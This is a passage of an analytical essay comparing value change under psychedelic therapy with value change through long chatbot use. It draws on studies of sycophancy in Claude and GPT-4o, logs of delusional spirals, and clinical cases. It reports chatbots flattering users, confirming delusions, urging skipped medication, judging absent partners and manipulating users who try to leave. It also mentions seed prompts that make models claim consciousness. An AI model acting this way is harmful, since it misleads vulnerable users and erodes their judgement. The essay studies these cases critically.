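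Another difficulty is that their definition compares a person's judgements with that person's own values, so it works best when those values are stable. If a chatbot changed someone's values completely, the person's judgements would fit the new values, and nothing would count as distorted. Finding no cases is therefore almost no evidence for or against value change.

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer when users have rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

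The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models also make fewer ordinary mistakes, so people may have had less reason to rate technical conversations, leaving personal ones as a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

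### From a small rate to a large count

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential. They call their assumption conservative. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion users, according to *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), OpenAI's recap of its September conference. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that this is a weekly figure and may count a person more than once, for example if they have several accounts. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

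If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, and Claude's rate applied to ChatGPT, there would be about 912,000 severe conversations a week. Both assumptions are shaky. Many people talk to ChatGPT more than once a week, and the two products may differ in their users, their topics and how readily they agree with users.

Severe cases are so rare that the classifier's mistakes also matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this doesn't rule out an error of that size. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the figure too low.

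A rate per conversation also understates the risk to a frequent user. If Martin talks about his marriage on 300 evenings a year and the 8 per cent rate for relationships applies to him, he should expect about 24 conversations with moderate or severe potential. Such conversations probably cluster among certain people, so he might have none or many more.

### Nineteen people in delusional spirals

A very different set of records comes from people already known to have been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 users, provided by the users or their families. The researchers advertised a survey on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth, and also recruited through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists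 referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these spirals are. The study also had no comparison group.

The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Moore and colleagues used an AI model to label each message, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time in a test sample. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

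After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. Chatbots were much more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had. Affectionate messages may have kept people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot will probably both say so and stay longer.

These logs are mainly evidence about beliefs. Roughly half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and a similar number discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user, who had talked with the chatbot about DMT and discoveries in physics, tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. That person's priorities may well have changed, but the researchers labelled delusions and attachments and did not measure priorities.

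### How training on approval can favour flattery

Post-training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that are rated highly, so its behavior depends heavily on what the ratings reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's models first learn to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. They then write their own answers, and several reward signals score these on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's guidelines, and whether users like them. Companies often do the scoring with a second model, called a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

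Suppose Martin tells a model that he lost his temper with his wife and asks whether he was in the wrong. The model could reassure him that anybody would have snapped after the week he has had, or it could ask how she might describe the argument. Say 55 per cent of users approve of the reassurance and 45 per cent approve of the question, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If every round of training multiplies the odds of reassurance by 55/45, its probability rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent after one round and to 88 per cent after ten.

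Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a slight preference among users can become a strong habit in the model, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. If another signal favoured the question by the same ratio, the two would cancel out, so the outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Martin gives his thumbs up that evening, before he knows whether the advice helped his marriage. A rating collected that early rewards an answer for pleasing him as he is now. It gives little reward for gradually making him easier to please, since any benefit would come in later conversations. A company that trained its chatbot on whether users were still talking to it a year later would also reward making them easier to please.

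Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held across topics. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief also got above-average approval. Approval was well below average where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. The reported approval rate for value judgements implies that the classifier flagged some actual cases here, unlike in the main sample. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply.

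The researchers also tested whether a preference model would reproduce this bias in users' ratings. They used an AI model to write 360 prompts that invited a distorting answer, such as a request to settle a moral question, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer from larger and larger batches. If it favoured distorting answers, they should have become more common among its picks as the batches grew. Their rate barely changed, which suggests that this preference model neither reproduced the users' bias nor selected against distorting answers.

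### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

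Before OpenAI released the update, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go by the users' reactions. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

The release began on a Thursday and was complete by Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March, according to dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. Not all of them would have used the new model in those few days, but no facilitator or school of facilitators could change how it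 interacts with so many people over a weekend.

OpenAI's account is strong evidence that one company can quickly change how a chatbot treats very many people, and fairly good evidence that training on approval contributed to the change. It does not measure what users believed or valued afterwards. In Moore and colleagues' sample, 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers could not identify the model that nine participants had used. They had too little data to say whether GPT-4o was worse than its successor, GPT-5, which also produced sycophantic messages.

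Central control also let OpenAI undo the change within days, whereas retraining thousands of facilitators who had all picked up a bad habit would take far longer. But restoring the old model did not reverse decisions people had already made with the new one's help. The quick repair also depended on people noticing the change, and they might not have noticed it if it had been spread over a year.

### Approval, engagement and aims of its own

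An optimising agent might cause a change like Martin's in at least three ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A system may be trained for approval without anybody intending to influence the user. The GPT-4o update is a documented case, and ratings of Claude conversations show the same pressure toward approval elsewhere. The preference-model test suggests that the effect of this pressure depends on the other reward signals.

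A company may instead want engagement, meaning that people use its product often and for a long time. OpenAI has a clear incentive to seek it. When ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI publicised that people spent four times as long on it as on the next largest AI app, and that its trial of advertising was already bringing in over $100 million a year. Radar Digital reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform by October 2026. These figures don't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations, and Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they do not optimise for time spent. They also cite a study of AI companion apps that used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. There is therefore direct evidence of such tactics in some companion products, but the evidence for general chatbots is mostly of a motive.

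The most worrying possibility is that a system has its own aim of changing what users value. Neither the Claude records nor OpenAI's account of the update supports this, but they would also be a poor way to detect it. A chatbot that flattered Martin in pursuit of a plan might write the same sentences as one that had merely learned that flattery gets high ratings. Telling them apart would take experiments on the system, such as testing whether it still pushed users in one direction when doing so earned it less approval.

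Helen's therapists also wanted her to recover, and they may have hoped that she would call her brother. A facilitator who relies on recommendations has a reason to please clients too. But Helen's therapists met her the next day to discuss the session, so they could learn something that a thumbs up the same evening would not have shown. Therapy and chatbot use can therefore both involve an optimising agent, and the difference is one of degree. It is largest when a company trains its chatbot almost entirely on quick approval.

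### Whether the influences cancel out

If the chatbot treated Martin badly, the number of other users makes that no better or worse. Scale matters for the combined effect on everybody, which depends on whether the chatbot pushes people the same way.

Imagine that one million people each talk to a facilitator or a chatbot, and that each of these advisers leans slightly towards either family or career. On a scale from 0 to 100, the leanings average zero but typically differ from it by 5 points (their standard deviation). Each adviser sees the same number of people and moves them by the size of its leaning. With *n* advisers whose leanings have a correlation of *r*, the typical shift in the whole population's average is:

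5 × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

| Who talks to the million people | Correlation | Typical shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 facilitators with 100 people each | 0 | 0.05 points |
| 10,000 facilitators with 100 people each | 0.1 | 1.6 points |
| Ten AI systems | 0 | 1.6 points |
| Ten AI systems | 0.5 | 3.7 points |
| One AI system | – | 5 points |

The numbers are invented, but they help answer the objection that many different systems will pull people in different directions. Ten unrelated systems would cancel out much of one another's influence, but far less would cancel if they had learned from similar text and ratings, which seems likely.

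The same reasoning applies to facilitators. Even a weak correlation between their leanings, perhaps from shared training or a shared psychedelic culture, would make 10,000 of them shift the average as far as ten unrelated AI systems. A widely prescribed drug could also have a large effect on a population if the drug itself moved people towards certain values, though nobody has yet shown that psilocybin does. So the difference in user numbers alone does not separate the two cases as clearly as it first appears to. Unlike AI, psychedelic practice has nobody who can change the influence on everyone at once.

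Users also lean in different directions. The same sycophantic chatbot that makes Martin surer that he should work less might make an ambitious colleague surer that she should work more. The average view would then stay the same while people moved further apart. Pollak and colleagues describe a possible end point in which society splits into countless "dyadic bubbles", each made up of one person and one AI system with their own standards for deciding what is true. This change would not show up in an average, or in a survey that asked only whether people had become more liberal or more religious.

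Chatbots may still affect many users in similar ways even if each one agrees with its own user. In the Claude records, the chatbot often judged absent people after hearing only the user's side, calling partners toxic or telling the user to leave. If chatbots tend to agree with the user, they will favour the user over the absent partner, parent or employer in millions of conversations, and users with quite different values could all become a little less patient with the people around them. Sharma and colleagues' data can't show whether this is happening, because that would require following the same people, and ideally their partners, for years.

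## Interviews, case reports and fieldwork: sessions, endings and recovery

The Claude records cover single conversations, so they can't show what happened to people afterwards. Interviewers, anthropologists and clinicians have studied far fewer people, but they have been able to ask how things turned out. Their accounts bear on two features of the comparison: Helen's session had a clear beginning and end, unlike Martin's year of conversation, and it is still unclear whether either of them could go back to how they were before.

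Going back can mean that heightened receptivity ends, that changed beliefs or values revert, or that the person can still compare the old outlook with the new one. This comparison takes more than memory. Helen remembers putting her career first, but if she now sees this only as a kind of blindness, she can't weigh it fairly against how she lives today. Most of her receptivity ends by the evening, when the psilocybin has largely worn off, but her old priorities may not return, and she may no longer understand their appeal.

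### Life after the drug has worn off

For *Navigating groundlessness* (2025), Argyri, Evans and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose picture of reality had collapsed after a drug experience. The researchers recruited them from a survey of 608 people whose difficulties after a psychedelic had lasted more than a day, choosing those who had described struggling to make sense of reality or their lives. Four of the 26 had taken no classic psychedelic (two had used cannabis, one MDMA and one hapé, a tobacco snuff). Only two said they had been free of significant personal difficulties beforehand. The interviews are good evidence of what this distress is like, but they can't show how common it is.

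Fifteen people felt that the world or they themselves had become unreal, and 12 could not stop trying to work out what the experience had meant. Fourteen withdrew from other people, often because they felt unable to talk about it. One man, whom the researchers call Elijah, took LSD at a friend's house when he was 24. The drug would have worn off within a day, but six years later he still wished he could "get back to how I used to be", and said that the person he had been was gone. He could compare his two outlooks and preferred the old one, but could not return to it.

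Some interviewees changed how they lived. Adrienne, an atheist dominatrix at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, had taken vows as a Buddhist nun by the end of it. Cal, who had smoked cannabis without knowing that it contained DMT, gave up thoughts of becoming a rabbi and became a pagan priestess. These are stronger signs of value change than the self-ratings in the King's College London trial, because other people can observe them. But such changes sometimes took years, and a single session can't be the only influence on a change that slow.

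Nearly all the interviewees said that "grounding" had helped, meaning activities like yoga, cold water and walking barefoot that brought their attention back to their bodies. Just as many mentioned support from other people. Some felt better once they treated what they had seen as a state of mind rather than a fact about the universe. Eight said that other people's spiritual interpretations had made things worse. Emine, who had taken psilocybin in an underground group ceremony, complained that one guide attributed everything to possession by an entity. When she emailed her guides for help after the ceremony, they told her to take more of the drug.

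For a later survey, *Learning from boundlessness*, Argyri, Fraser and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 90 people who said that psychedelics had changed them significantly and for a long time. When asked about their understanding of reality, 82 per cent said that it had changed, but only 11 per cent described a shift in purpose and values. More people described such a shift when asked about their understanding of themselves (23 per cent) or their intuition (17 per cent). Depending on the overlap between these groups, 23 to 51 per cent mentioned purpose or values in answer to at least one of the three questions. None of the questions was directly about values, so the results do not show that psychedelics change beliefs much more often than values. The percentages also do not show how often psychedelics have these effects, because the advertisement sought people who had changed.

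Only seven of the 90 had had just one transformative experience, and 18 had had more than ten, so Helen's single session is unusual. For many people, the series continues after each session ends, and others may be interpreting the experience for them between sessions.

### Two weeks at a shamanic centre

*Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* (Dupuis, 2021) describes such a series in detail. Dupuis, an anthropologist, did 18 months of fieldwork in the Peruvian Amazon between 2008 and 2013, mostly at Takiwasi, a centre that treats addiction and also runs two-week ayahuasca seminars for foreigners. Its leader, the French doctor Jacques Mabit, taught that many troubles come from "infestation" by demonic beings, an idea he borrowed from Catholic theology.

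Adrien, a Frenchman in his early twenties, felt cold, thirsty and afraid during his first ritual, and for a while he saw Mabit as a devil. In a group discussion the next day, Mabit suggested that the fear belonged to a parasitic spirit that was afraid of being driven out. Adrien told Dupuis that the diagnosis looked like paranoia, and that telling clients they are possessed is a way to make money. But he didn't rule it out, and Mabit encouraged him to check for himself at the next ritual, where he had visions of spirits leaving him. By the end of the fortnight he accepted the diagnosis, and he asked Dupuis to forget their first interview, saying his doubts had been "projections of his demons".

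Dupuis uses this case to argue against psychedelic "brainwashing". French officials and anti-cult groups had accused Takiwasi of mental manipulation, and France banned ayahuasca in 2005. Dupuis saw people who wavered, joked about the demons and made bets, rather than the automatons of the brainwashing model, who are conditioned to believe whatever the group tells them. One participant, who did not consider himself a Christian, went to Mass partly because it would be better to be on the right side if the stories were true. Others rejected the teaching and said they would never come back. Those who came to believe had usually tried to test the teaching against their own experience, which Dupuis calls experiential verification.

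Dupuis is right that these people were thinking for themselves, but this is only partly reassuring, because Adrien's test was to take another dose of a drug that makes people suggestible, among people who had already told him what he might find. Dupuis compares this to "epistemic gaslighting", in which someone leads a person to doubt their own judgement. Once Adrien had attributed his doubts to a demon, he no longer treated them as evidence against the diagnosis. He still remembered his earlier view clearly, but he could no longer consider it fairly.

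The changes often reverted. When Dupuis interviewed some of the participants several years later, many had dropped the beliefs they took home from Peru. In France, where the authorities regarded such centres as possible cults, participants began to wonder whether somebody had manipulated them. Those who kept up the practices were more likely to keep the beliefs. The ayahuasca had worn off for everyone after six to eight hours, so that can't explain why only some people reverted.

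These beliefs were about spirits, but they also guided behaviour to some extent. Adrien, for example, stopped making a hand gesture that he thought might let spirits in. Nobody knows whether a change like Helen's would depend as much on the people around her. If she went back to an office where everyone stayed until nine, she might slowly start to care about promotion again without deciding to.

### Delusions during long chatbot use

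In published cases, AI-associated delusions usually build up over weeks or months. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 spent weeks telling a companion chatbot that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. Her phone held thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months, and some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low-grade fever and a racing heart, so a physical illness may have played a part.

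In another case, the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks after starting an antipsychotic, he had hardly improved and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah. He said Noah was the only person who understood him. The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

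Night-time use and isolation appear in these accounts, but it is hard to know what they contributed. The young man had social anxiety and had withdrawn from other people before he turned to Noah. The girl had stopped sleeping, which can cause psychosis or be a symptom of it, and late-night chatting could be a cause or a result. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, lists socially isolated patients among those at risk, but one of the "cases" in its table is a commentary by other experts, not a patient.

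The young man improved after he cut back on using the chatbot. He agreed with his clinicians to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief, supervised tasks. He also joined an in-person support group. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense, and he grew disappointed that the chatbot had misled him about his medication. But the clinicians had also switched him from tablets to long-acting injections, so he was finally getting his full dose. His recovery closely followed the injections, and the change in his chatbot use may have contributed little.

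### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some researchers often call these cases "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the term groups together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to keep apart. One published definition covers any psychiatric symptom that starts or gets worse after intense or prolonged use of AI. This would include an anxious person who worries more and sleeps badly but has not lost touch with reality.

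They also argue that the content of a delusion is weak evidence of which illness caused it. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead someone to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, and each needs different treatment. The same is true of delusions about chatbots. Delusions also involved the latest machines long before chatbots existed. In 1810 a doctor published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

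The term "AI-induced psychosis" also names a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis", which would make a complicated illness sound as if it had one simple cause. They suggest that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, doctors would be seeing far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. This argument is weak without a count of new cases. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. But many of these people may have been ill already, so the figure is weak evidence for either side.

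The disagreement over the term is smaller than it looks. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but they propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy. Osler put "AI psychosis" in the subtitle of the 2025 paper. Nielsen and Osler concede that an alarming name may help to hold companies to account, though it may also make users too ashamed to seek help. "AI-associated delusion" doesn't imply a cause, but using it doesn't justify assuming that all the patients have the same illness.

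The part of their paper most useful for a case like Martin's is about people who aren't deluded. They suggest that a long relationship with an agreeable chatbot may cause "existential drift", a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary. Other people have their own view of the world and so resist ours, but a chatbot may feel like another person while mostly repeating the user's view. Martin might come to find his colleagues' long hours absurd without holding a false belief about them. This is closer to value change than anything in the clinical cases, but it is an untested philosophical proposal.

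### When the two influences combine

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took a large amount of psilocybin at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT. He said he was using it for "post-psychedelic integration", which a facilitator might otherwise have helped him with.

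He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness, suggested ways to promote his revelations, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. Like Adrien, he had tried to test his belief, but in a way that was likely to confirm it.

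He was no longer intoxicated when he reached hospital, but his delusions continued. Doctors detained him, treated him with an antipsychotic and banned ChatGPT as part of his care plan. He improved over two weeks, had a milder relapse into elevated mood, and recovered during a further six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped taking the antipsychotic. He later described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, and that nobody can tell how much the chatbot added. Morrin also co-wrote the paper on virtual psychopharmacology, which suggested that a chatbot might have more influence in the weeks after a psychedelic session. The case fits that suggestion but is a poor test of it, because the man had a manic episode after taking four drugs.

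The claim that this combination is common comes mainly from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people whose chatbot had taken on a mystical personality and whose posts increasingly promoted it. She lists psychedelics and heavy cannabis use among the strongest predictors, along with mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. She thought that most of these users were not psychotic, but that the majority were worse off for the relationship.

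Lopez's method can't establish that psychedelics make people more vulnerable. She had no comparison group, and finding psychedelics mentioned in 40% of affected accounts, for example, would be striking if the figure for similar unaffected accounts were 5%, but not if it were 35%. People drawn to mysticism may also be more likely both to take psychedelics and to ask a chatbot about its soul. Nor does she say how recently people had taken the drugs, and a trip ten years earlier could hardly have left someone suggestible in 2025. Her observation is a good reason to run a controlled study, in which researchers could ask new chatbot users about their drug history and then follow them over time.

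### Sudden awakenings

Lopez also describes a change that looks sudden. Many of the users reported that they had "awakened" their AI, or that an entity had "emerged" in the conversation. These reports multiplied in early April 2025, almost all from people using GPT-4o. In the pattern she describes, a person's earlier interests then faded from their posts, and the AI's personality and ideas replaced them. By the summer, the AI was writing nearly everything that some of these people posted.

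In these stories, the AI supposedly wakes up, not the user. A burst of reports in one month doesn't mean that each person changed suddenly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late March and gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations on 10 April, and either update could have started many gradual changes at about the same time. But some users had pasted in a ready-made "seed" prompt written to bring out such a personality. Lopez tried a few of these, and about half of them worked. A user could therefore get an ordinary assistant to claim it was conscious within a few minutes.

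Someone who believed the announcement would have changed their picture of reality in an evening, about as fast as they might on DMT. So change through AI can be sudden, and Adrien's case, which took two weeks and several rituals, shows that psychedelic change can be slower. But the awakening stories don't show a sudden change in values. A user who now campaigns for AI rights every evening might always have cared about the oppressed, and only have come to believe that chatbots are among them.

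### Whether a chatbot's influence wears off

A chatbot's influence has no set end, unlike a drug's effects. The man who had taken psilocybin later recalled that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply". Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, which can develop without intoxication. On this view, stopping would be more like giving up gambling than waiting for a drug to wear off.

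In the cases where use stopped or fell, somebody usually had to act. The girl's parents took away her phone, and hospital staff kept the man off ChatGPT. Lopez found that users most often broke away when the AI told them too blatant a lie. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Around that time, people still caught up in the pattern often began posting about their old interests again. This suggests that at least part of the change reverted, and it is some of the only evidence on the AI side about how people chose to spend their time. But users campaigned for GPT-4o's return, and OpenAI brought it back within days. Some users had also saved descriptions of their AI's personality to recreate it in another company's model.

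Martin closes the app every night. If he were receptive only because a friendly conversation put him in a good mood, his receptivity would fade soon afterwards, and each evening would be a bounded session. But if he is receptive because he trusts the chatbot, closing the app won't end his receptivity, since he will trust the chatbot just as much tomorrow. For him, the nearest equivalent of coming down would be losing that trust. This can happen quickly, as it did for the users who caught their AI in a lie, but it may never happen.

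Even then, his priorities might stay as they are. The man who recovered from psychosis gave up his grandiose beliefs but then spent a lot of time studying consciousness and altered states. Nobody recorded how much he had cared about these subjects before, so this may not be a change. His case does show that someone can have a strong interest in a subject while fully rejecting the delusions that once went with it.

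Martin may find it harder than Helen to compare his two outlooks, because no particular day separates them. Helen can ask herself what she wanted the week before her session. But Martin may have a written record of what he said about his job and family month by month, while Helen has to rely on her memory. The man in Shah and Morrin's report gave them the transcript of his conversation. He had put the same prompt into a different model and received a suggestion to talk to a doctor. The 19-year-old deleted his history to weaken the chatbot's influence on him. That was probably sensible, but it left him without a record of how his thinking had changed.

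## Whether later endorsement makes a value change acceptable

Helen and Martin are both glad they changed, and argument alone does not explain either change. The simplest defence of both changes is that Helen and Martin approve of them. If Helen still prefers her new priorities after a year of ordinary life, it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone else could object.

The argument from endorsement is that no agreed measure ranks family against career, so the best available judge of whether a value suits Helen is Helen herself, once she has thought it over. Even if a drug, a good mood or familiarity played a large part in the change, it is therefore acceptable as long as she approves of it on reflection.

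*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) discusses a similar standard used in law, which judges an intervention by whether it makes people better off by their own judgment. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a desire is a person's own if the person identifies with it, wherever it came from. He accepted that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would still be responsible for acting on it, because circumstances outside our control shape everyone's character.

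"Acceptable" can refer to keeping a changed value or to causing the change. Suppose Helen's therapists had secretly decided that she ought to work less and steered her towards that. They would have wronged her even if she later thanked them. But it would not follow that she should go back to putting her career first, and forcing her back would be a second wrong. Her approval is a good reason to let her keep her new priorities, but a much weaker reason to think that the therapists behaved well.

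### When the new values do the judging

The main objection is that Helen judges the change by the values it gave her. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has the best-known example. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth now wants to work all day, and she approves of this completely when she reflects on it.

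Ann and Beth have the same present attitudes, so a test based only on those attitudes must give both the same result. But Mele thinks only Ann's values are autonomous. Worse, Beth does better on the test the more thorough her manipulators are, because skilful brainwashing would remove the doubts that clumsy brainwashing might leave.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically. Most methods of training AI treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their model, a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own way of scoring what the AI does, and the AI's actions can move the person between them. Their imaginary user Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so being shown one scores −100 by his original preferences. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores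 each one at +100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at three steps in a row, the total depends on which of Bob's preferences are used to score them.

| Whose preferences count | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |

An AI that judges its influence on Bob by what the final Bob would approve of is applying the argument from endorsement. Under this rule, the AI should convert him even if it has only one step to work with, and Carroll and colleagues call the rule "carte blanche" for influence. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, a child might hate piano lessons at first and later be grateful to the parent who insisted. Disapproval turns into approval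 in both stories, so something else must explain why most people object to converting Bob but not to the piano lessons.

Some real users are a little like Bob. In the Claude records, Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, then acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed belief rather than regret. But users who had sent romantic partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot often regretted it almost immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

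One explanation is that people notice a bad influence when their old standards survive it. Someone who sends a cold message can still see that it falls short of how they like to treat people, whereas someone whose picture of the world has changed has lost the belief that would have exposed the mistake. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values. Some of the believers may also have changed their minds later. These findings concern beliefs and actions, but if the same pattern holds for values, a person's approval is least informative when their values have changed most deeply.

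Later approval can be uninformative even when nobody has manipulated the person. Paul and Sunstein argue that people's own judgement may give no single answer about a life-changing experience, because they might be happy whichever way they chose. Helen might have been just as glad a year later if she had received a placebo and then a promotion. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare could settle some of these cases, but it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

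### What a person can know beforehand

If approval afterwards comes too late to be impartial, the alternative is for Helen to approve in advance. *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), explains why this is difficult. In Paul's example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before, which a mere human could not understand. You can't compare the two lives, because you have lived only one of them. Your friends' enthusiasm is poor guidance too, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

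Paul describes real choices with the same structure, such as having a first child or getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime of deafness. These transformative experiences teach people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way, and they also change what people care about. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time usually does only the first. When an experience does both, Paul thinks people can't choose rationally by imagining how they would like the result, but they can still decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

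Paul's critics reply that people can know a good deal in advance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Someone who looks after a much younger sibling learns something about parenthood, and a person with a strong imagination can build on that. People can also use statistics. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, an expectant mother might conclude that she has an even chance of finding it so. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that the expectant mother would first have to know that she is not in a group with different odds, such as women who decline an epidural.

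Helen was in this position. Before her session, the researchers could have told her what proportion of earlier volunteers were pleased with their experience, but not whether a woman estranged from her brother, with a career she valued above nearly everything, would be in the majority. The volunteers who said they were pleased were also judging the experience after it had changed them, like the people in Paul's example who have already become vampires.

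Martin never had a choice of this kind, because no single evening's conversation was important enough to make him stop and ask who he would become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love as working in the same way. Coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but after some decades people may find that their preferences and plans have changed beyond anything they could have imagined. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), an interview with Paul, asks whether our preferences before or after becoming social media users should count, but most users never reach a moment at which they could have answered that question.

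Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a more hopeful account of gradual change. Callard describes people who work towards a value they only partly grasp. Someone who signs up for a classical music class may find the music dull but suspect it has something worth hearing. The student has a reason to listen, but not yet a music lover's reason. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. On this view, the change can be rational from beginning to end, without a leap from one set of values to another, because the person directs it towards something they are trying to see more clearly.

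Either case could be aspiration. Helen joined the trial because she was depressed, but if she already suspected that she was wrong about her brother, the session may have been one step in a change she had begun herself. If she first had the thought under the drug, her change is closer to Paul's leap. Martin may have brought up his father because he was trying to become a better son. But aspirants depend on other people to tell them when they have missed the point. A music teacher who praised every lazy remark would leave the student feeling cultivated but hearing no more in the music than before, and a sycophantic chatbot could mislead Martin in the same way.

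### How the value came about

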